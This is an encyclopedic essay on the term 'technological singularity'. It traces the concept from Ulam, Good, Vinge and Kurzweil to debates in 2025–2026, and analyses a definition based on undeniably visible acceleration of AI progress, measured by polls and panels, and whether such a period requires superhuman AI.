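# The singularity as a visible period of accelerating AI progress

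## What "the singularity" has been used to mean

The technological singularity, usually shortened to "the singularity", is a hypothetical time when technological progress becomes so fast that it transforms human life. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) drives the change. Some writers define the singularity as the moment when a machine first surpasses human intelligence, and others as a point past which nobody can predict anything. The word has also come to be used more loosely for a period when new AI systems arrive in quick succession and no reasonable person can deny that progress is accelerating. Such a period may or may not produce a vastly superhuman machine. Whether this looser usage can serve as a definition depends on what acceleration is and how well people can see it. The history of the word helps with both questions, because most of the present confusion goes back to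 its first few users.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

A singularity in mathematics is a point at which a function stops having a finite value. The function 1/x has one at zero, since its value grows without limit as x approaches zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give infinite density. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied it to technology. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, in the memorial article *John von Neumann* (1958), recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. The wording is Ulam's, since he put quotation marks around another of von Neumann's remarks in the same paragraph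 but not around this one, although later writers often print it as von Neumann's own.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, introduced intelligent machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people could, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument is only a few lines long and does not establish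 how much better each new machine would be or how long each round of design would take.

Good did not use the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, first applied it to Good's idea in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, because nobody can see into either. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012), by Nikola Danaylov, reprints the passage. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does the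 same, an intimate link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good but saw that they were talking about different things. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He also expected the approach to the singularity to be visible, as machines took over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas became commonplace ever sooner. When he began writing in the 1960s, a new idea seemed to need decades to reach the wider culture; by 1993 the delay felt more like eighteen months. He conceded that this might just be his own imagination failing with age, and similar caution applies to any evidence of this type.

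The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word popular. In "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described the singularity as a "future period" of technological change so rapid and so deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. He forecast that machine intelligence would match human intelligence within about a quarter of a century, then improve its own design and merge with its makers, bringing about the singularity. In his questions and answers on the book, he put the singularity in 2045 and said it would be marked by technical progress too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He wrote that growth rates would stay mathematically finite but would look vertical to the people living through them.

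Vinge describes the singularity as an event with a specific cause, while Kurzweil describes it as a period with a distinctive character. People who have used the term more loosely in recent years follow Kurzweil in treating it as a period, but leave out most of what he thought would happen during it.

### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007, the different meanings of "the singularity" had become so confused that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, sorted them into three schools of thought. In a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

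The accelerating change school holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, while people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong form of this view is that technological change follows smooth, usually exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive. Kurzweil is the school's best-known advocate.

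Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable. A person must play chess at least as well as a computer to know where it will move, and would likewise have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it will do.

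The intelligence explosion school follows I. J. Good. It argues that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The school's strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until machines far more intelligent than any human reach physical limits.

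Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's curve for computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts both the event horizon claim that such predictions are impossible and the intelligence explosion claim that progress would outpace the old curve. He also objected to definitions that don't lead to any conclusion, since a thesis needs both premises and a conclusion. An older usage, for instance, placed the singularity at the time when technological development is fastest, just before it slows, and Yudkowsky found that nothing followed from this. His objection has some force against any definition that only picks out a period of fast change, though a definition can still be useful for stating a claim that other evidence must then support.

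Three years later the list was longer. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), collected nine meanings from the literature.

| Sense | What the singularity is |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change alongside |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology |
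| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organisation, such as artificial successors to humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics |
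| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and speeding up turns into slowing down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time |

The table lists the different senses but doesn't show how common each was. Sandberg judged that three groups of senses dominated, much the same three as Yudkowsky's, and that few people, if any, thought infinite progress plausible. He also noted that writers mix the senses, and that Vinge's own essay uses several. Writers differ on whether the change involves a single system or small group or the whole economy, and on whether it happens on the timescale of a computer's operations or of human history. They also disagree on whether the word refers to a point, a process or a long historical trend. Sandberg thought the name itself also did harm, because readers assumed that a "singularity" must involve a mathematical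 infinity and dismissed the whole subject as unphysical.

Some critics already wanted to drop the word, and researchers who study the risks of AI largely did. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to shape that field, complained in it that people had used the term "confusedly in many disparate senses". AISafety.info, a site that explains the field to newcomers, describes the word as inconsistently used and no longer common among people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. They instead talk about an intelligence explosion, or a "takeoff" that may be fast or slow. These terms allow finer distinctions. For example, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better AI software from one that also needs better chip designs and one that needs both plus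 faster chip production.

In 2025 and 2026, several technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, revived the word outside the field when they announced that the singularity was under way.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow programs, such as a chess program that may beat every human player but be unable to do anything else. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, notes that the label AGI can help readers avoid confusing human-level AI with such narrow programs, though the post itself uses the term "AI".

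A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom's 1997 definition, which Danaylov reprints, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields. It leaves open whether the intellect is one computer, a network or living tissue, and whether it has subjective experiences.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* calls the first human-level system AI₀ and the first system beyond human level AI₁. Each system AIₙ then creates a more intelligent successor AIₙ₊₁, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in machine intelligence that such a loop might drive. The loop does not guarantee an explosion. If every generation took a year to build the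 next, and each improvement were the same size, the loop would produce steady progress. AISafety.info also notes that recursive self-improvement could be gradual, at least at first.

Exponential growth is growth by repeated multiplication, whereas linear growth is growth by repeated addition. A quantity X grows exponentially when its rate of change is proportional to its size (dX/dt = rX), and it then doubles every (ln 2)/r units of time. At 7 per cent a year, the doubling time is about ten years, however large X becomes. (In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the curve goes to infinity at a finite date.) Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. For months the owner sees only small patches, and he goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water. Seven doublings multiply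 the pads by 128, and he returns to find that they cover the whole lake and the fish have died.

Kurzweil calls the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve". The phrase is useful but a little misleading, because an exponential curve has no special point at which it bends. Any stretch of it has the same shape as any other after a change of scale, so where the knee appears depends on how the axes are drawn and who is looking at the graph.

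### Two senses of acceleration

People who agree that AI is accelerating often mean different things by it. The weak sense is that progress is faster now than in some earlier period, and the strong sense is that the rate of progress is still rising.

An index of AI capability that gains 10 points a year for a while and then 20 points a year has accelerated in the weak sense. If it keeps gaining 20 points a year, the weak claim remains true when the present is compared with the earlier period, even though progress hasn't sped up since the change. An index that gains 10 points one year, then 20, 40 and 80 in the following years, is accelerating in the strong sense. Gains of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would also qualify, because each yearly gain only has to be larger than the last. Two measurements of the rate are enough to establish weak acceleration, but the strong claim needs a series of measurements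 that continues to the present.

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the unit of measurement as well as the sense of "accelerating". If a quantity goes from 100 to 200, 400 and 800 in successive years, its yearly gains are 100, 200 and 400, which is strong acceleration. But it doubles once each year, so it does not accelerate when measured in doublings. Kurzweil claimed that many technologies show "double" exponential growth, in which the exponential rate itself increases. That would be strong acceleration in either unit.

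### What observers can see and what a number can show

Definitions of the singularity also differ in what must be true before someone can say it has begun. Under a perceptual definition, the singularity is a period in which observers can see progress accelerating. The loosest meaning in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the debate about AI risk, is a period of rapid change, which becomes a perceptual definition if observers must be able to see the change clearly. Kurzweil's marker is progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow, so it also depends on observers, but on their failure to keep up.

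Under a quantitative definition, the singularity occurs when a measured quantity meets a mathematical condition. Infinite progress and the inflexion point, both in Sandberg's list, are definitions of this type. Another would be that the singularity starts when research runs at twice its former pace.

The choice between the two descriptions also applies to Vinge's definition and others that require a superhuman mind, even though they name a thing that somebody has to build. To say whether such a mind exists yet, people must either recognise for themselves that a machine outthinks them or set a test with a stated pass mark.

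The two kinds of definition can give different answers about the same years. If progress jumped from 10 points a year to a steady 20, everyone might find the change undeniable, but it would not meet a definition that requires the rate to keep rising. A quantity can also follow its equation exactly for a long time before anyone notices, as in the lake example.

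## Defining the singularity as a period when acceleration is undeniable

People who use "the singularity" for a visible speeding-up of AI seldom spell out what they mean, and the usage has no founding text to consult. It amounts to a perceptual definition with four conditions:

1. The singularity is a period, not a point in time.
2. Progress in AI accelerates during that period.
3. The acceleration shows in many new systems and results.
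4. No informed observer can reasonably deny it.

Each condition in the definition excludes some cases, but none requires a superhuman machine. A startling result, such as a program's victory over a Go champion, is a single event and does not show that progress has sped up. Publicity about systems that improve no faster than their predecessors involves no acceleration. If a laboratory makes its research ten times faster and keeps this secret, progress accelerates but outsiders can reasonably deny it.

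In 2026 the definition of the singularity began to affect public argument. Sam Altman said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk had been saying the same since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) says that the term has a precise meaning, the point that Vinge defined in 1993. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, doubted that later generations would identify any single moment as the singularity, and ruled out such a moment this decade. Both positions are compatible with the view that a period of undeniable acceleration had begun.

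### What the conditions leave open

"Progress in AI" could refer to test scores, the number of new systems, the length of the tasks they can finish or how widely people use them, and these can change at different rates. Suppose developers release four models a year, each 5 points better than the last on some index, and later release eight a year, each 2.5 points better. The number of releases doubles, but the index still rises by 20 points a year. A definition that requires many new systems and results makes it easier to mistake more frequent releases for faster improvement, because releases are the easiest sign of progress to notice.

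Specialists also leave the variable unstated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* calls it "obviously true" that progress has been fast, since GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not exist a year earlier, but adds that few people seem to say exactly how fast. Those three models show that a lot happened in a year. Showing acceleration would require a similar list for an earlier year and a way to compare the two.

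How long the singularity lasts depends heavily on which earlier year is used for comparison. Suppose an index gained 10 points a year through 2022 and has gained 20 a year since. Compared with 2022, progress will still be faster in 2040 if the gains stay at 20, so the singularity would never end. Compared with the year five years earlier, progress is faster only until 2027. The period would be over in 2028, even though the machines would be improving as quickly as before. In the strong sense of acceleration, the steady years after the jump don't count.

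The word "informed" narrows the audience but doesn't say exactly who counts. Staff at AI laboratories work with new systems before release, outside researchers read papers and run their own tests, and most other people encounter AI through products. A survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) suggests how far apart such groups can be. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. This is only indirect evidence, because people who disagree about the future can still agree about the present. Still, groups whose forecasts for one skill differ by up to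 nine years will probably not find acceleration undeniable in the same year.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

The most serious ambiguity is in "undeniable", which may mean that nobody in the chosen group denies the acceleration. One stubborn person could then postpone the singularity for ever, so this reading needs a threshold, such as 90 per cent agreement. The word may also mean that nobody could reasonably deny the acceleration, because the available evidence leaves no good ground for doubt. People sometimes keep denying something long after the evidence has settled it, or all accept something the evidence leaves open because everyone around them does.

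### Relatives in print

The earliest version of the idea already involved observers, since Ulam wrote that accelerating progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. Kurzweil describes observers who see finite growth as vertical and lose track of what is happening. A perceptual definition needs observers who can follow events well enough to tell that they are speeding up. The two accounts are compatible because people can tell that progress is accelerating without being able to follow its details.

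Fortune (2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as an "unmistakable break" and contrasts it with Altman's, which begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. Altman therefore treats the singularity as a period, but his version fits the perceptual definition badly, because an informed person living a normal daily life may reasonably doubt that anything exceptional is happening.

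Other writers also define the singularity as a period, but do not require observers to recognise the acceleration. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes a change that lasts perhaps a decade at most and must be set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans. The same chapter describes a much milder usage at Singularity University, which teaches courses on fast-improving technologies. There the word covers the disruption of a single industry, as when digital photography displaced film. Growth is slow at first, which disappoints enthusiasts, and then becomes fast. Most observers notice the acceleration only after it has caught them out, and then complain that nobody warned them.

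The closest match in the academic literature is *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025), which defines the singularity as a period of greatly accelerated technological advance in which major breakthroughs come within extremely short times. Together, the breakthroughs must fundamentally change the human condition within a span that matters to an individual life. By the end, problems that matter to people would be solved in periods as short as days or weeks. Erden regards infinite acceleration as an idealisation and compares the actual process to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice. This definition is more demanding than the perceptual one because it requires a transformed human condition as well as fast progress. It also depends less on opinion because it doesn't require anyone to notice the change, although in practice people could hardly miss one of that size.

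Some philosophers define the period by its cause. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* discusses the idea that advances in large AI models will lead to a period of rapid, recursive self-improvement. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but treats it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change the models' capabilities in ways that matter for safety. A related definition is a period of rapid progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This sets an earliest possible start that does not depend on public opinion, although "contribute" is vague, since a program that corrects typing errors in research code already contributes a little. A sharp acceleration that came entirely from more money and more human researchers could be a singularity under the perceptual definition, but not under a causal one.

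In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) explicitly hold that a singularity requires an AGI, copies of it, and public awareness of it. They treat public awareness as certain to follow, based on a rhyme that says a secret shared by four people is no secret. The rhyme is weak support, and it concerns only whether the news gets out. A perceptual definition also requires observers to find the news convincing.

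Lara and colleagues offer a "formal metric" for how near the singularity is, but it does not measure visibility. They list nine abilities, such as learning, creativity and reasoning, and seven milestones, such as the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov. They then use Bayes' theorem to raise their confidence in each ability, milestone by milestone. The theorem multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, the Go program AlphaGo raises their confidence in the ability to combine simple skills into higher ones from 75 to 92 per cent. The odds rise from 3 to 1 to about 12 to 1, so the researchers must be treating AlphaGo's play as about four times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

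The final result, an 83 per cent chance that AGI will come about, is the average of the nine figures. Two of those figures stay at their starting value of 50 per cent. An AGI would presumably need all nine abilities, and if the abilities were independent, the chance of having them all would be the product of the figures, which is about 14 per cent. The metric also depends at every step on probabilities that its inventors chose, so it relies on judgement about as much as a perceptual definition does.

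### Whether the singularity would depend on our responses

Philosophers call a concept response-dependent when its application depends on how certain observers respond. "Funny" is the usual example. Roughly, a joke is funny if and only if it tends to amuse suitable people in suitable conditions. A joke can still be funny when its audience is asleep, because those conditions aren't suitable, but it is hard to see how a joke could be funny if it could never amuse anyone who understood it. Mass, by contrast, doesn't depend on observers' responses, so a two-kilogram stone would have the same mass if nobody had ever lifted it.

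Once someone has chosen a measure and a reference period, the rate of progress has either risen or not, and everybody could be wrong about it. On the perceptual definition, however, a period of acceleration counts as a singularity only if it is plain enough for informed people to recognise. The term "naked-eye comet" works similarly, because the comet exists independently of us but is classed as naked-eye only if people can see it without a telescope.

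Opinion alone could not create a singularity under this definition, because progress must actually accelerate, even if the whole world already believes that it has. Opinion might still be able to prevent or delay one. Suppose a laboratory automated its research, sped it up tenfold and told nobody for two years. The acceleration would begin at the start of those two years, but the singularity would begin only at the end, when people learned about the acceleration, even though the machines had not changed at that moment.

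How much the singularity depends on people's responses varies with the meaning of "undeniable". If it means that people actually agree that progress is accelerating, a singularity could start or end because public opinion changed, for example through a documentary or censorship. If it means that denying the acceleration would be unreasonable, people's actual responses are irrelevant. Acceleration could then be undeniable while most people ignore it, just as a comet can be visible to the naked eye when nobody looks up. Whether this second reading still makes the singularity response-dependent is partly a question of terminology, since it depends on whether people's responses create the standards of good reasoning.

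### Everyone sees it, and everyone knows that everyone sees it

A further complication is what observers know about one another's knowledge. A fact p is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it (written Kp). It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it (KKp), everyone knows that too (KKKp), and so on without end.

The difference can determine what people do. Suppose ten officials have each privately concluded that AI is accelerating. Each would support an emergency measure if the others would, but none wants to be the only one to propose it. Because each assumes that the others are unconvinced, no one proposes it.

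Now suppose they take a secret vote and a clerk emails each of them the result, ten out of ten. Each now knows that the others are convinced. But an official who isn't sure the others have opened the email may suspect that they still feel alone and will stay silent, and so may stay silent too. If the clerk had read the result aloud with all ten in the room, no one would have this doubt, because each would have heard the result, seen the others hear it, and seen them notice that everyone had heard. The officials could then act at once, even though they would have learned nothing new about AI from the announcement.

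"Everyone sees it" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. The perceptual definition in its evidential form requires neither mutual nor common knowledge, only evidence that leaves no room for reasonable denial. But many of the social effects people associate with a singularity, such as new laws or a rush to change careers, depend on what people expect of one another, and they may arrive much later than the evidence. Public declarations by executives do not create common knowledge that the singularity is here. When Altman says on a podcast that it is, it can become common knowledge that he said so, but not that he is right. A well-publicised poll comes closer, because people learn from it what others believe and also know that others have been told the results.

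### Settling the question by poll or panel

Polls can also make the definition checkable. A user of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, set up a monthly poll on whether "weak" AGI exists, where "weak" means only that the system need not be able to handle physical objects. The poll deliberately leaves AGI undefined. At the start, a third of respondents said that it already existed. A second poll, with almost the same question about superintelligence, was due to begin in September 2024. Traders bet on whether the superintelligence poll will have a yes majority within six months of the first month in which more people answer yes than no to the AGI poll. The market thus measures the speed of AI progress entirely by changes in opinion.

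A yearly version, Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, calls its approach descriptive rather than prescriptive. People have proposed many criteria for AGI, and nobody knows which of them others will settle on, so the poll leaves the meaning to future respondents. A poll on the singularity could work in the same way, by asking each month whether AI progress is undeniably accelerating. The meaning can drift, however, because people may raise their standard for AGI each time the machines improve, in which case a majority may never say it has arrived. People who have bet on the result can also vote in the poll that decides it, which gives them an incentive to vote for the outcome they bet on.

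Letting one person decide whether the singularity has happened avoids the problem of a crowd's standard drifting, but the result then depends heavily on that person's judgment. In Manifold's *How many years until the singularity?* (2022), the creator promises to close the market when a self-improving AI "outpowers the combined might of human civilization". One trader asked what would happen if such an AI were powerful but stayed under human control, which he saw as a large quantitative improvement on existing tools rather than the qualitative shift he associated with the word. Someone confirmed in a reply that only a runaway singularity would count. The criterion, though dramatic, still needed interpretation once the trader raised a case it didn't clearly cover.

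Restricting the vote to experts raises the question of which experts. The outcome of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms because he considered such experts biased. *Frontier Watch*, a proposal for a "Singularity Index", tries to avoid this bias by questioning qualified people in isolation from incentives. It recommends asking who profits when people believe a predicted date, and describes the index's current reading as preliminary. However, excluding the people with the most to gain from a declaration of acceleration often means excluding those who have seen the newest systems.

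A standing panel removes some of the vagueness by fixing a written definition in advance and judging only whether a system meets it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asks whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent probability and, supposing that it happens, put the date at 2050.

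People can still interpret a written description differently. When the panel's organisers wrote three scenarios for AI in 2030, some respondents thought the slowest had already come true, while a critic thought it described something close to AGI. Forecasts about a panel also depend on whether the question asks for the share who will say yes or the probability that a majority will. Someone certain that exactly 30 per cent will say yes should answer "30 per cent" to the first question and close to zero to the second.

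A looser test would be to wait for scientific consensus, but "consensus", like "undeniable", has to be defined by how many people must agree and whose opinions count. In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* asked experts and analysts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 328 people who took part in the canvassing, 231 answered its questions on AGI, and their opinions were almost evenly split.

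The invented figures below show how much these choices matter. For each year, they give the percentage of each group that agrees AI progress is clearly faster than in a fixed earlier period.

| Year | Laboratory staff | Outside researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| 2 | 72 | 48 | 27 |
| 3 | 84 | 61 | 38 |
| 4 | 91 | 74 | 46 |
| 5 | 94 | 83 | 57 |
| 6 | 95 | 88 | 69 |
| 7 | 96 | 91 | 78 |
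| 8 | 96 | 93 | 82 |

With a threshold of 80 per cent agreement, the singularity begins in year 3 for laboratory staff, year 5 for outside researchers and year 8 for the public. With a bare majority, it begins in years 1, 3 and 5 respectively. At 95 per cent, it begins in year 6 for laboratory staff and never for the other groups. A single poll of the whole population would in effect give the public's date, because the other groups are so small. The machines are the same in every case, so anyone who announces a date from such a poll has to state the group and the threshold. A careful pollster would also specify how long agreement must last, since otherwise a single month's change in opinion could start or end the singularity.

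### Evidence or opinion

The best argument for the perceptual definition is that it needs no agreed measure of intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises a version that does need one, in which self-improving artificial agents quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". Applying that definition requires a scale on which being ten times as intelligent means something, and no such scale is generally accepted. Marcus points out that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI may have advanced a long way on some and little on others. Under the perceptual definition, observers can see that mathematics and programming have sped up without first deciding how much these matter relative to, say, common sense.

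A developer also cannot satisfy the definition by doing well on one benchmark. A company that trains a model on questions like those in a test can raise the score without making the model much more useful. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* warns against narrow measures, giving the example of somebody who defines happiness as the number of smiles per day. That person would understand happiness less well than before, and would have done better to keep the vague notion. The post adds that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2, a well-known AI test, would not show that a system was an AGI. A definition that draws on many systems and results is harder to game. A company can still stage five launches where one would do, but misleading people who use the systems every day, in many different jobs, is harder than raising a single test score.

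Critics can object that the perceptual definition seems to gain this robustness by replacing a fact about machines, whether they are improving faster and faster, with a fact about what people think. People's opinions respond to advertising, fashion and the news as well as to technology. In the invented table, the singularity's starting date moved by seven years even though the machines were the same.

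Defenders of this definition reply, with good reason, that whether people can reasonably deny acceleration depends on the evidence, not on how many people deny it. Tobacco companies kept denying that smoking causes lung cancer long after the evidence had made the denial unreasonable, however many people believed them. On this view, agreement in a poll or panel doesn't make acceleration undeniable. If a panel agrees after examining good evidence, others have a reason to think that the evidence is strong, but the panel can still be wrong.

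The reply works, but it makes the definition somewhat less simple. Anyone who claims that the evidence rules out reasonable denial has to say what has accelerated and since when. No single index has to settle the matter. Several imperfect measures that rise together, each with different weaknesses, can be more convincing than one good one, much as a doctor may be sure of a diagnosis from a group of symptoms when no one symptom would be enough. But the perceptual definition still requires some kind of measurement, so it can't be used to avoid measuring progress.

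The reply also reveals a gap in the definition, because an acceleration can be undeniable but small. Suppose progress rose from 20 points a year to 21, and researchers confirmed this on so many independent tests that nobody could reasonably doubt it. New systems would keep appearing, slightly faster than before, and the period would meet all four conditions, but hardly anyone would call it the singularity. To exclude such a case, the definition has to say how big the speed-up must be, which is a quantitative condition.

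## Whether the singularity requires a superhuman or "godlike" AI

Requiring the period to produce a machine far more intelligent than people would also exclude small accelerations. The perceptual definition allows for such a machine but does not require one, and many writers think this leaves out the main feature of the singularity. How serious the omission is depends partly on how powerful the machine would have to be.

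### What "godlike" could mean

"Godlike" has no technical definition, and people use it for very different levels of ability. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* applies it both to the machines in Vinge's novels, which become godlike almost at once after crossing some threshold, and to present-day AI that has become extremely good at mathematics. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Vinge used the same multiple in 1993, when he imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. His number has a clear meaning as a measure of speed, since such a machine would do 24 hours of human work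 in about a minute and a half.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence asks for less, because an intellect can greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field and still be bad at something. It doesn't say how much "greatly" is. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
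- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers uses "AI++" as another name for superintelligence, and his "AI" is roughly what others call AGI. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology think tank, complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ when he presented the argument in a talk. Chalmers's 2010 article does define them, but its definition of AI++ relies on the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a person, which nobody has a scale to measure.

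Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. Chalmers likewise stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence.

Even AI++ would be far from omnipotent, because the laws of physics would apply to it too. No signal travels faster than light, so a computer as wide as the Earth would need at least 40 milliseconds to send a message from one side to the other. Chalmers accepts that physics, and perhaps a finite supply of energy, would stop machines from improving forever. But he doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits, so a machine could still look godlike to us.

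### Superhuman intelligence as the essence

Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity because he expected superhuman minds to speed up progress about as much as human minds had. Animals adapt and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A rush of inventions from minds like ours would not bring another change of that size, so Vinge dismissed it as a "glut of technical riches".

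Vinge also described how history might look without a singularity. In this scenario, engineers fail to automate the design work needed for better hardware, so computers become very powerful but then stop improving, and nothing ever "wakes up". Vinge thought that people would probably regard this as a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress. The years before the plateau could easily meet the perceptual definition of the singularity, even though Vinge offered the scenario as an example of a world without one.

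Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made a similar objection in July 2026, during the dispute over whether the singularity had begun. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* quotes him as telling Business Insider, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Marcus cited Good's 1965 article and considered the essential element to be something far beyond any human.

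The claim that the singularity requires a superhuman AI is not very strong if it is only about the correct use of the word, which has never had one settled use. A better argument for the claim concerns why people care about the singularity. Thorstad describes it as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. Faster progress need not have that result. If AI doubled the speed of drug discovery, people could still decide which drugs to test and whom to treat. A machine that outthought everyone might take such decisions away from people, whether or not progress had seemed fast beforehand.

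### Acceleration without superintelligence

The accelerating change school's core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, which contains nothing about superhuman minds. Chalmers recognises a similar "loose sense" of the singularity, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. He prefers what he calls the core sense, an intelligence explosion of the type Good described, and sets aside a very strict sense in which speed and intelligence become infinite.

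Kurzweil only partly supports the loose sense of the singularity, because he also expects machine intelligence to overtake humanity. Fortune includes this in its summary of his version. Someone who thinks acceleration is enough has to go further than Kurzweil and say that the period would still be a singularity if no machine ever overtook us.

The case for going further is that progress affects people in the same way whatever produces it. A cure for cancer would save the same lives whether one vast intellect or ten thousand ordinary ones discovered it. If cures, materials and new machines came faster than hospitals, schools and courts could adapt, the disruption would also be the same, so Vinge's glut of riches could be either a crisis or an anticlimax.

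Most of the older literature holds that the singularity does require superhuman AI. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) draws on several years of work at the Sapience Project, a London think tank, including two conference tracks and a book of essays by advocates and critics. Eden found that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features. The first is superintelligence, which he describes as minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores lose their meaning. The second is acceleration, either in a quantity such as computing power per dollar or economic output, or in the timing of historical milestones. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in human history beyond which we cannot foresee events.

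This finding depends heavily on the word "careful", since Eden can call an account without superintelligence careless. Sandberg, who sat on the Sapience Project's board, had already collected several senses of the term that do not mention superintelligence. Eden and his colleagues also left it out of an earlier definition, because they took it to be implied. The finding is therefore good evidence of what most specialists had in mind, but it doesn't show that the other usages are incoherent.

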